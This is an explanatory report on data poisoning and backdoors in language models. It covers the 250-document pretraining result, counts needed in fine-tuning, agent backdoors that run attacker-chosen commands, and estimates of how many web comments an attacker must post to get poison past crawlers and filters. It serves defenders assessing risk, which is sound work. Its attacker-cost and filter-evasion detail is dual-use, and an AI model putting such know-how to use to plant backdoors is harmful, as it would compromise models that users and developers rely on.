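# Attacker leverage in corrupting AI systems: what an attack takes and what defence is worth

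## Ways to corrupt a model and how to measure an attacker's leverage

Data poisoning means putting examples into a model's training data to change how the model behaves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. It also lists large-scale attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after less than a day of contact with Twitter users. Those systems kept learning from whatever people sent them. Today's large language models do most of their learning before release, but they learn from far more text, taken from across the public web, where almost anyone can write.

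Anyone who has to protect such a model, or judge whether someone else has protected it, needs to know roughly how much work an attack takes. That depends first on which stage of training the attacker can reach.

### How developers build a language model, and who can reach it

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer feeds the model text drawn mostly from the web and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Filters remove some of the junk beforehand, but the remaining text affects the weights whether or not it is true or well meant.

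Pretraining yields a base model, which is good at continuing text and poor at following requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on sample requests with good answers. In preference training, people (or other models) compare two answers, and the developer shifts the model towards the preferred one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts, such as code that passes its tests. The developer then connects the model to other software. A model that can browse, edit files and run commands in pursuit of a goal is called an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes roughly this sequence, and adds that developers keep updating models after release, often by further fine-tuning.

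The training stages differ enormously in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family whose data and code are public at every stage. The family's 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run. Pretraining and two short follow-up stages took about 47 days, and post-training took nine. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining figure. A team of people could plausibly sample and check the post-training data, but the pretraining data is too large for human review.

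| Stage | What goes in | Who outside the developer can add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, public and private datasets | Anyone who can publish or comment on a page that a crawler visits; dataset publishers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests with good answers | Contractors and vendors; users whose chats the developer reuses |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers with a verdict | Crowd workers who give the verdicts |
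| Reinforcement learning | Tasks and a way to score them | Suppliers of tasks and scoring software |
| Deployment | Pages, files and tool results that the agent reads | Anyone who wrote them |

Many parties contribute to the training of a current frontier model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), the company's own crawler, private datasets from third parties, conversations from products such as ChatGPT (subject to opt-outs), synthetic text from its own and other firms' models, and material made by vendors. The text alone exceeds 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic describes a similar mix in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and says that workers from outside platforms help with preference selection.

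*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) assumes that post-training data is usually private and safe. That seems fair if the attacker is a stranger on the web, but less so if the attacker works for a data vendor. Researchers have studied attacks through vendors much less than attacks through the web.

The deployment row describes prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in text it reads, such as a web page. The injected text doesn't change the model's weights, so it has to reach the model each time. Poisoning does change the weights, and every copy of the model carries the change. An attacker can combine the two, since a poisoned model may still need to be shown a particular string.

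### Backdoors, and why ordinary tests miss them

Suppose someone wants a model to switch from English to German whenever an odd string appears. They write documents that are in English up to the string and in German after it. A model that trains on enough of these documents learns that the string predicts German. This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, here the odd string. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the model switches to German on 920 of 1,000 prompts that contain the string, the rate is 92%.

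Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran this experiment as a stand-in for more harmful ones. They measured three rates, all of which a careful attacker wants to be high: how often the attack succeeded, how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it stayed in English when the prompt contained a similar but different string.

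Success rates from different experiments are not always comparable, because the experiments may allow different numbers of tries per prompt. Hu and colleagues give the model 32 tries at each prompt and count a success if any of them produces the planted behaviour. This is reasonable, since a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But a behaviour that appears in 5% of single tries would score about 81% on this measure if the tries were independent.

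Ordinary evaluations miss backdoors because their questions do not contain the trigger, so a good score is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Hu and colleagues pretrained clean and poisoned versions of the same models, and at 4 billion parameters the poisoned ones averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks against 58.3% for the clean one. On separate, ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models never produced the planted command. More questions of the same kind would not help much, because even a trigger of three words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has over 100 trillion possibilities. The near-miss results also suggest that a tester who gets close to the trigger may see nothing unusual.

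### What attackers want

Some attackers don't need a trigger. NIST's taxonomy separates poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance from poisoning that changes its output on selected inputs. For language models, it helps to divide attackers' aims into general damage, a shifted belief or preference, and triggered behaviour, because each needs a different test.

General damage is the easiest to notice because the model gets worse for everybody, and NIST observes that standard performance metrics usually show it. A developer who tests before release will probably catch the problem, though possibly after paying for the training run.

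An attack that shifts a model's beliefs or preferences needs no trigger and affects every user who raises the subject. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) mixed short question-and-answer texts favouring one of two rival companies into pretraining data. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The rate was 52.5% for a clean base model of 1.3 billion parameters, which is close to chance, and 71.2% when 0.01% of the training tokens were poisoned. A maths or coding benchmark is unlikely to detect such a change. An evaluator would have to ask about that specific pair of companies and compare the results with those of a clean model, because a slant could reflect what honest people write on the web.

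Triggered behaviour gives the attacker the most control with the least exposure. It matters most for agents, because the planted behaviour can be an action. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that made an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing on the user's machine. The categories overlap. In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish only after a trigger, which is general damage limited to the moments the attacker picks. The number of poisoned examples needed to produce gibberish may not be enough to produce a dangerous command or a change of opinion, so a claim about how easy poisoning is should always specify the behaviour.

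### How percentages made large models look safe

For years researchers described the size of a pretraining attack by its poison rate, the poisoned share of all training data (by tokens, unless stated otherwise). The intuition was that clean text dilutes poisoned text, so an attacker facing twice as much clean data would need twice as much poison. Earlier studies therefore gave the attacker a fixed share, such as 0.1%, whatever the size of the model.

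If that assumption holds, larger models are much harder to poison, because training data grows with the model. Under the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, the best use of a fixed amount of computing power is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters then gets 12 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 12 million. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so the attacker needs about 7,000 of them. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, the same percentage is about 155,000 documents. NIST cites a compute-optimal estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters, which would require over 6 million poisoned documents.

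This calculation holds only if the amount of poison needed scales with the data, but Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried, up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the absolute number of poisoned examples is what matters, larger training sets help the attacker, who has more places to plant text without having to write more of it.

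Much of the literature still reports poisoning rates. Converting a rate into a number of poisoned documents requires the size of the dataset and the length of the documents. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, Hu and colleagues' headline rate of 0.1% means 100 million poisoned tokens, or nearly 60,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

### Estimating the attacker's effort

Attacker leverage is the control an attacker gains over a model relative to the effort spent, set against what prevention costs the defender. Comparing the cost of the attack with the cost of the model measures what the developer stands to lose if the only remedy is to train again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost any attack looks cheap by that measure. Preventing the attack through filtering, testing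 and access controls may cost far less than developing the model again.

In other parts of security, costs favour attackers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, note that defenders carry high fixed and recurring costs, while an attacker can produce each additional convincing phishing message for almost nothing. It is unclear whether poisoning works the same way, because the text is cheap to write but most of it may never reach the model.

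Graf and colleagues capture this with a short calculation. Let n be the poison count that leaves the behaviour in the finished model, and let p be the inclusion probability, the chance that text an attacker tries to place on a web page ends up in the final training data. The attacker must then try n/p pages. A defender can add a filter on top of the usual cleaning. If its recall, the share of poisoned items that it catches, is r, only a fraction 1 − r of the poison gets past it, and the estimate becomes:

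Documents to place = n / (p(1 − r))

The example here is a developer who trains a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, the largest case that Souly and colleagues tested. This model is small by current standards. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run at $2.75 million. Computing needs grow roughly with parameters times tokens, so pretraining the smaller model at the same efficiency would take only about $40,000 of rented GPU time. The case is still convenient because the published evidence on pretraining poisoning extends to this scale.

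If n is 250, p is the 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimate for comments on public web pages, and there is no extra filter, the attacker has to try about 190,000 pages. A filter with 90% recall raises that to 1.9 million, and one with 99% recall to 19 million. Catching half the poison only doubles the attacker's work, but going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten, so a defender should care a great deal about what a filter misses.

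These figures are rough, partly because of their inputs. Souly and colleagues measured their figure of 250 documents at the end of pretraining, whereas n refers to the finished model, after post-training. The poisoned items also differ in length. Their documents average 1,680 tokens, while the comments that Graf and colleagues simulated average 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens. If the volume of poisoned text matters more than the number of separate items, the attacker needs about 8,400 comments to match 250 documents, and the estimate rises more than thirtyfold.

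The developer's sampling also affects p. Ettinger and colleagues started from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens. A developer who drew 260 billion tokens evenly from a pool that size would keep about 3% of it, and p would shrink in proportion. Repetition has the opposite effect. The Olmo 3 recipe deliberately repeats some of its better-scoring text, so one poisoned page could count several times.

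The formula also gives only an average. If every placement succeeded or failed independently, an attacker who aimed to land 280 documents would land at least 250 about 95% of the time. But poisoned texts tend to resemble one another, and a filter that recognises one may well recognise nearly all of them, so the realistic outcomes are closer to all or nothing. A filter with an average recall of 90% could stop one style of poison completely and never catch another.

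The expression leaves out money and harm. Two hundred thousand comments cost little to post on sites that are open to anyone, but a lot on sites that check accounts. A backdoor in a chatbot lets an attacker do less harm than the same backdoor in an agent with access to a company's servers. The expression also doesn't allow for attackers who work at different stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that earlier research assumes a single adversary with a fixed budget, and studies several who act one after another during training. An attacker who gets a corrupted model or software package into the developer's supply chain doesn't have to place any documents.

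## Counting the poisoned examples an attack needs

An attacker who needs n poisoned examples in the final dataset has to try n/p pages, so any error in n causes a proportional error in the estimate of effort. A defender who assumes n is 2,500 when 250 would be enough overestimates that effort tenfold. For pretraining, the best evidence on n comes from experiments that Souly and colleagues published in October 2025.

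### The 72-model experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of data. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

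To teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger, the researchers began each poisoned document with ordinary text, then added the trigger and a long run of random tokens. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a base model at any point in training. A backdoor that makes an assistant comply with harmful requests is harder to measure during training, because it shows only after safety training has taught the model to refuse.

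They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the passage and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token. If every token had a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30, as if the model were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens each time. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and recorded how much the trigger raised the average perplexity. They judged that a rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. Because the rise is averaged over prompts, it can't be converted into an attack success rate.

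The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it had raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size by the end of training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published curves in which the smallest model was, if anything, the hardest to poison. At 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model responded last and ended with a rise of only about 240, while the three larger models ended with rises of roughly 400 to 520. At 500 documents, the rises for all four models ended between about 355 and 460.

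The smaller of the two counts that worked was 250, but the minimum may be lower. In the runs with 7 and 13 billion parameters, perplexity began to climb after the model had seen between 100 and 150 poisoned documents. A run with 150 might have succeeded, but the researchers didn't try one.

The runs with half and double the data best isolate the effect of dilution, because only the amount of clean text changes. The 600-million-parameter model was trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and each time the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

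The average document length of 1,680 tokens gives the poison rates:

- Poisoned tokens: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000
- Share of the 600-million-parameter model's 12 billion tokens: 0.0035%
- Share of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion tokens: 0.00016%

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of nearly 22 without weakening the attack. A share this small makes spot checks almost useless for the developer of the 13-billion-parameter model. If every document were 1,680 tokens long, the training set would hold about 155 million of them. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, and would need to read nearly 1.9 million for a 95% chance.

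### Other behaviours and other ways of mixing the data

To check that the result wasn't specific to gibberish, the researchers repeated the experiment with the switch from English to German. They saved money by resuming the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, from its halfway point. They trained it for up to 300 steps on mixtures of clean and poisoned text. In each step, the model processed a batch of 1,024 sequences and its weights were then adjusted once.

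The experiment varied the share of poisoned sequences in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned sequences the model had been trained on, and the amount of clean text between them made little difference. These rates are hundreds to tens of thousands of times higher than 0.00016%, so the experiment supports the main result but doesn't test it under the same conditions.

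The model did need more poisoned sequences in total when they made up a larger share of each batch. In a separate test, the attack worked well after four batches made entirely of poison, whether they started a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway or almost at the end. Four batches contain over 4,000 sequences, about 16 times the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. The comparison is loose because the two behaviours differ, but it suggests that packing poison into a few steps wastes much of it. Poisoned text scattered across the web would mostly avoid that problem, because developers normally shuffle their training data.

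### Counts in fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues chose a more harmful behaviour, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had very little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface. When they taught that model to switch to German, attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

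For each poisoned example in the Llama experiment, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so the number of refusals rose and fell with the number of poisoned examples. The hundredfold increase in clean data consisted of harmless requests. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute the backdoor, but not whether training on ten times as many refusals would protect a developer better.

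The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, cutting GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Lower learning rates also raised the number for Llama. A developer can't simply lower the rate as a defence, though, because the model would also learn less from the good examples.

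The attack on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were spread throughout the data. When they all came at the end, 20 were no longer enough but 100 were, and the attack needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean ones than after 10,000. So clean data can offer some protection when it comes before the poison, though Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. When they used a learning rate that declined over the run, poison at the end had little effect because the last steps were so small.

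Other researchers have since reported counts for different attacks. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) examines poisoned examples that contain only a word of agreement, with no harmful content. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share and attach to an existing model. *SilentCall* (2026) studies agents that make hidden calls to software tools.

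| Source | Attack | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Backdoor in an adapter | 19 | About 50% success |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Backdoor in an adapter | 23 | Over 90% success |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Compliance with harmful requests | About 50 | Success levels off |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo switches to German | 50–90 | Over 80% success |
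| *MetaBackdoor* | Trigger based on input length | 90 | 91% success on average |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool calls by an agent | About 1,000 | Most runs reach 90% success or come close to doing so |

*SilentCall*, in the last row, reports 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters and counts a backdoor as installed only if it works on at least 90% of triggered inputs. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples and never happened below 750, even in datasets where nearly half of the examples were poisoned. This is strong evidence against measuring the poison an attack needs as a percentage of the dataset. The number needed also varies widely between attacks, since this one, which targets an agent's tool use, took over ten times as many examples as most of the simpler ones.

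Counts measured on one model don't carry over neatly to others either. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes attempts to plant several kinds of backdoor in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the results showed no clear pattern by size. Most of the models readily learned to misclassify triggered inputs. Llama-3.1-8B did so only 2–15% of the time, yet it was the easiest to train out of its refusals.

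### The log log n formula

Souly and colleagues also looked for equations that link attack success to the poison count and the size of the dataset. With n again for the poison count, and D for the number of fine-tuning examples, their equation for GPT-3.5-turbo is:

Attack success rate = (2/D)^(0.9^n)

Solving for the count needed to reach a success rate s gives:

n = ln[ln(D/2) / ln(1/s)] / ln(1/0.9)

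The formula takes the logarithm of the dataset size n twice (log log n), so the number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly. For 80% success, the formula gives 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundred times more data raises the count by about 17%.

The formula's counts are clearly too low, since the measured runs needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples. Rounding could be the reason, because a base of 0.94 rounds to 0.9 but would give 54 and 63. The increase is 17% either way, so the formula is more useful for the trend than for the count.

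Even the trend is uncertain. The researchers used symbolic regression, in which a computer combines basic operations to find a simple formula that fits the data. They warn that many formulas behave alike over the range they tested, and that choosing different operations or data points could produce a different formula. The GPT-3.5-turbo experiments covered only three dataset sizes. A count that grew as the dataset size to the power of 0.034 would also rise by 17% between the smallest and the largest. Extended to a billion examples, the log log formula adds another 16% and the power law another 37%, a difference that would hardly matter to an attacker. But both extrapolations assume that only the dataset size changes between a small fine-tuning job and a huge one. The researchers' formula for Pythia's pretraining doesn't include dataset size.

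### Why the count might stay constant

Nobody has established why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. One hypothesis is that clean data rarely contradicts a rare trigger. If a string never appears in ordinary text, clean documents give the model no direct evidence about what should follow it, however many there are. This fits the runs with half and double the data. The hypothesis also predicts that if the trigger were a common phrase, the model would keep learning the normal continuation from clean text, and an attack should need more poisoned examples as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues used strings that ordinary text almost never contains, so their experiments can't test this prediction.

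Souly and colleagues suggest that for an attack to succeed, a model may need a certain number of separate gradient steps (adjustments to its weights) on poisoned data. Fifty poisoned examples contribute to only one step if they are in the same batch, but to fifty steps if each is in a different batch. This would explain why attacks needed more poisoned examples when the poisoned batches contained a higher share of them, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis and leave it for later work.

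The researchers also point to earlier findings that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data they receive. This can't be the whole explanation, because doubling the data for a model of fixed size didn't raise the number of poisoned examples needed, even though the model was no better at learning from few examples. The hypothesis may still explain why the 600-million-parameter model responded more slowly.

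These explanations imply different numbers of poisoned examples for frontier models. If poisoning works because no other training text contradicts the examples, the number needed should stay roughly flat for rare triggers. If larger models need fewer examples, it could fall below 250. Defenders have no good reason to expect the number to rise with scale, but they can't rule it out.

### Where the evidence stops

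The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and all the models trained from scratch were dense, meaning they use every parameter to process every token. Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. These experiments don't show whether this difference makes a rare association easier or harder to plant.

Today's developers also train on many more tokens relative to model size. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model received about 170 tokens per parameter in its main pretraining run. Souly and colleagues used at most 40, and only for the two smaller models.

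The most important limit on the 250-document result is probably the kind of behaviour that was planted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could install a complex data-theft policy in a frontier model. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant vulnerable code or bypass safety guardrails. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents for their agent backdoor, and it never worked after post-training at any model size, although the documents were only about 200 tokens long.

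The experiments don't show whether a defender should count documents or tokens, because Souly and colleagues didn't vary document length separately. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page bigger. A bigger page would help the attacker if the volume of text matters, but it would help less if the model needs many separate training steps, unless the developer splits the page into pieces and shuffles them.

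### Does scale make poisoning easier?

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as scale increases. They conclude that attacks become easier, because larger datasets give attackers more places to insert text. Their experiments don't show that attackers get more places, which depends on how developers build larger datasets.

Suppose two developers draw from the same pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens. One takes 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters, and the other takes 260 billion for a model with 13 billion parameters. A poisoned page in the pool has about a 1 in 750 chance of ending up in the smaller dataset and a 1 in 35 chance of ending up in the larger one. If both models need 250 poisoned documents, the larger model is much easier to poison, because the attacker has to get nearly 22 times as many pages into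 the pool to poison the smaller one.

The advantage runs out as developers use up the pool. Olmo 3's main run of 5.5 trillion tokens is more than half the size of its 9-trillion-token pool. Adding licensed books or synthetic text to the dataset gives an attacker who posts on the web no new opportunities, and stricter filtering removes some. The number of pages on the web matters only if the attacker was short of pages. Anthropic says that attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into the training data, not by the exact number of examples they could insert.

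Some separate evidence suggests that model size helps the attacker. Hu and colleagues' backdoor took hold more often in larger models that received the same amounts of clean and poisoned data. Together, the evidence supports a working assumption that larger models are no harder to backdoor with rare triggers. Any claim that they are easier to backdoor should rest on how a particular developer collects its data.

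### General damage still depends on the share

The argument changes if the attacker wants to make the model worse for everybody. Such an attack has no rare trigger to separate the poison from the clean data, and every good document pulls the model back towards normal text.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage in models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. They added gibberish or language-switching examples to the pretraining data and compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size, trained for the same time. Their examples did contain a trigger, but they measured perplexity on ordinary clean text. The relative increase approximately followed a power law:

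(Perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poison rate, and C and a are fitted constants. Doubling the poison rate doubles the damage if a is 1, quadruples it if a is 2, and raises it by about 41% if a is 0.5.

A standard argument would predict an exponent of 2. If the training objective changes smoothly as poison is added, and the clean model is at a smooth minimum of the loss, then a small amount of poison shifts the weights in proportion to ε, and the loss rises with the square of that shift. Halder and colleagues prove that only whole-number exponents are possible under these conditions, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers.

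They suggest that the cause is heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry a lot of the information. In a simplified model that they can solve exactly, a parameter q describes how heavy the tail is. The exponent is 2 − 2/q when clean data is plentiful in every direction the model has to learn. It is q/(q + 2) when some directions get only a few clean examples, so that one poisoned example can dominate. With q = 2, the exponents are 1 and 0.5. They acknowledge that the link from this simplified model to real language models is a hypothesis.

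If the same 420,000 poisoned tokens are in a dataset of 260 billion tokens instead of 12 billion, ε falls by a factor of nearly 22. With C fixed, the damage falls by the same factor if a is 1, and by a factor of about 4.7 if a is 0.5. More clean data therefore protects against general damage, though it did almost nothing against the backdoors. The exact protection is hard to predict because both C and a changed with model size and training time. The poison rates tested were also higher than in typical backdoor studies. The theory suggests that the exponent could change at very low rates, so the formula can't be trusted at 0.00016%, the rate in the larger dataset.

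Attacks that shift a model's beliefs probably fall in between. If an attacker praises a company that thousands of other pages discuss, those pages compete with the poison, but pages about cooking don't. The relevant share may then be the poison's share of the text on that subject, though this is a guess. Graf and colleagues' result for rival companies, at a poison rate of 0.01%, can't settle the question without runs that vary the amount of honest text about the same companies.

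### Choosing a count for a defence plan

A defender should start with the behaviour that would do the most harm and the training stage the attacker can reach, then look for the closest experiment. For a simple backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model, measured at the end of pretraining, 250 poisoned documents is a reasonable central figure. A cautious defender would also repeat the calculation with 100, because perplexity began to rise soon after the larger models had seen that many. With 100, the earlier estimate of 190,000 pages to try falls to about 77,000.

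For an attack that makes an agent run a dangerous command after post-training, 250 poisoned documents seem too few. Hu and colleagues got success rates below 2% with 2,500 documents, even with 32 tries per prompt, so a plausible range starts in the thousands, though it is very uncertain. For fine-tuning data, 20 to 100 examples is a sensible range for simple behaviours. The estimate of about 1,000 for hidden tool calls is a better guide to attacks on agents, but it comes from one model, so a defender who relies on it should leave a wide margin.

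That margin should allow for the attacker's skill as well as chance. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and found that attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used, so an attacker who chooses well can manage with fewer.

Developers who do their own fine-tuning can measure how many poisoned examples an attack needs instead of relying on someone else's figure. They can plant a harmless behaviour, such as switching languages, in several test copies of the model, using a different number of poisoned examples in each and keeping their real learning rate and data order. This takes little compute compared with pretraining. The result is only a rough guide to harmful behaviours, and testing with random poisoned examples will make the model look safer than it is against a careful attacker.

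A poorly chosen count usually has recognisable faults. It may be a percentage without the dataset size, or a number of documents without their length. It may come from an experiment on gibberish output when the worry is an agent with access to company servers, or from a single run at one learning rate. Treating 250 as a safety threshold is a particularly bad sign, because the success of an attack with 250 examples doesn't show that one with 200 would have failed. A defender should also be suspicious of a plan that looks adequate if an attack needs 250 examples but inadequate if it needs 100, because the evidence can't reliably distinguish the two.

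## Estimating what it takes to get poisoned text into training data

Getting poisoned text into a training set is harder than writing it. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, announced the 250-document result, it said that "almost anyone can create this content". But a crawler also has to collect the page, the developer's software has to keep the right part of it, and the page has to pass filters that discard most of the web. Earlier research on poisoning had largely skipped these steps. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published HALFLIFE, a method for estimating the inclusion probability, p, one step at a time.

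### Following a comment from the web page to the dataset

HALFLIFE multiplies three probabilities:

p = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an attacker can put text on a page someone else runs. P(captured) is the chance that text placed there survives when a crawler saves the page and software strips it to plain text. P(not filtered) is the chance that the captured text survives the developer's cleaning.

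Graf and colleagues applied this to comment sections. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid spamming real websites, they replaced comments in the stored copies with short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival. They then put the altered pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3.

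| Step | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The rule-based filters remove pages that come from blocked addresses, are unusually long or short, or contain too many symbols or too much repetition. The quality filter is a small classifier whose pass mark depends on the page's topic. Together, the last three steps let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Graf and colleagues also removed duplicate pages, but this made no difference.

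Multiplying the stages gives an inclusion probability of 0.134%, or about 0.13%. This is a better figure to use than the 0.15% given in the paper's introduction, though the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Whether a page passed the filters seems to have depended much more on the page than on the poison. The cleaning steps passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% with poison, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. This makes sense because the filters accept or reject whole pages, and a comment of 37.5 words changes most pages very little. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. A developer shouldn't count ordinary cleaning as a defence against poisoning, because it removes planted comments mainly by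 removing most of the pages they are on.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But an attacker would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page that has comments. The two percentages also have different denominators, crawled pages for the first and documents that passed the filters for the second.

### How many comments for the 13-billion-parameter model?

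To get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, the attacker has to try 190,000 pages. Nearly 97% of these have no comments, and a program can skip them. The attacker therefore posts only about 6,300 comments, of which roughly one in 25 reaches the dataset.

For a defender, the number of comments is the more useful measure of effort, because loading a page takes almost no work and posting is the step that websites try to control. Writing the comments with a small commercial model would cost a few dollars at most. Zhang and colleagues put the price of such models at under $1 per million tokens, and 6,300 comments of 50 tokens come to about 315,000 tokens. The estimate allows for generated text costing several times as much as text the model reads.

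The estimate could be too high, because it assumes that the attacker picks pages at random. The English-language filters remove about 60% of the pages that reach them, presumably because most of those pages are in other languages. An attacker can see what language a page is in, and commenting only on pages that pass these filters would cut the number of comments needed to about 2,600. Graf and colleagues add that developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools give attackers useful information, although nobody has established how much it helps. They also expect poisoning to be easier in languages with little text online, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the text.

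The reasons to think that 6,300 is too low are stronger. A page that displays comments may no longer accept them, or may require an account. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. Even on those pages, a spam filter or moderator may block a comment. The researchers also tested three automated ways of posting on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, and all three worked. But they used default settings that allowed anonymous comments, so the test shows that automated posting can work, not how often real sites would let a comment through.

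The attacker may also need more comments because each one is much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used. If the attack depends on the total amount of poisoned text rather than the number of documents, the attacker has to get about 8,400 comments into the training data instead of 250. Longer comments would reduce that number, but they would also make up more of each page, which might trigger the filters.

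The table below changes one assumption at a time. The 10% acceptance rate is illustrative, since there is no measured figure. The last row uses the earlier assumption that the developer draws 260 billion tokens evenly from a pool of 9 trillion.

| Changed assumption | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Attacker uses only pages that need no account | 820,000 | 6,300 |
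| Sites publish one comment in ten | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| Volume of text matters, not number of documents | 6.3 million | 210,000 |
| Developer keeps 3% of its cleaned pool | 6.5 million | 220,000 |

These corrections multiply, so if the last two both apply, the attacker has to post over 7 million comments rather than 6,300. Anyone who quotes the smaller figure should state the assumptions behind it.

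Timing adds further uncertainty. Graf and colleagues altered pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so their estimate assumes that the crawler visits after the comment appears and before anyone deletes it. A crawler may not return to a page for months, but a comment that stays up has several chances to be collected, because developers often combine crawls from different dates.

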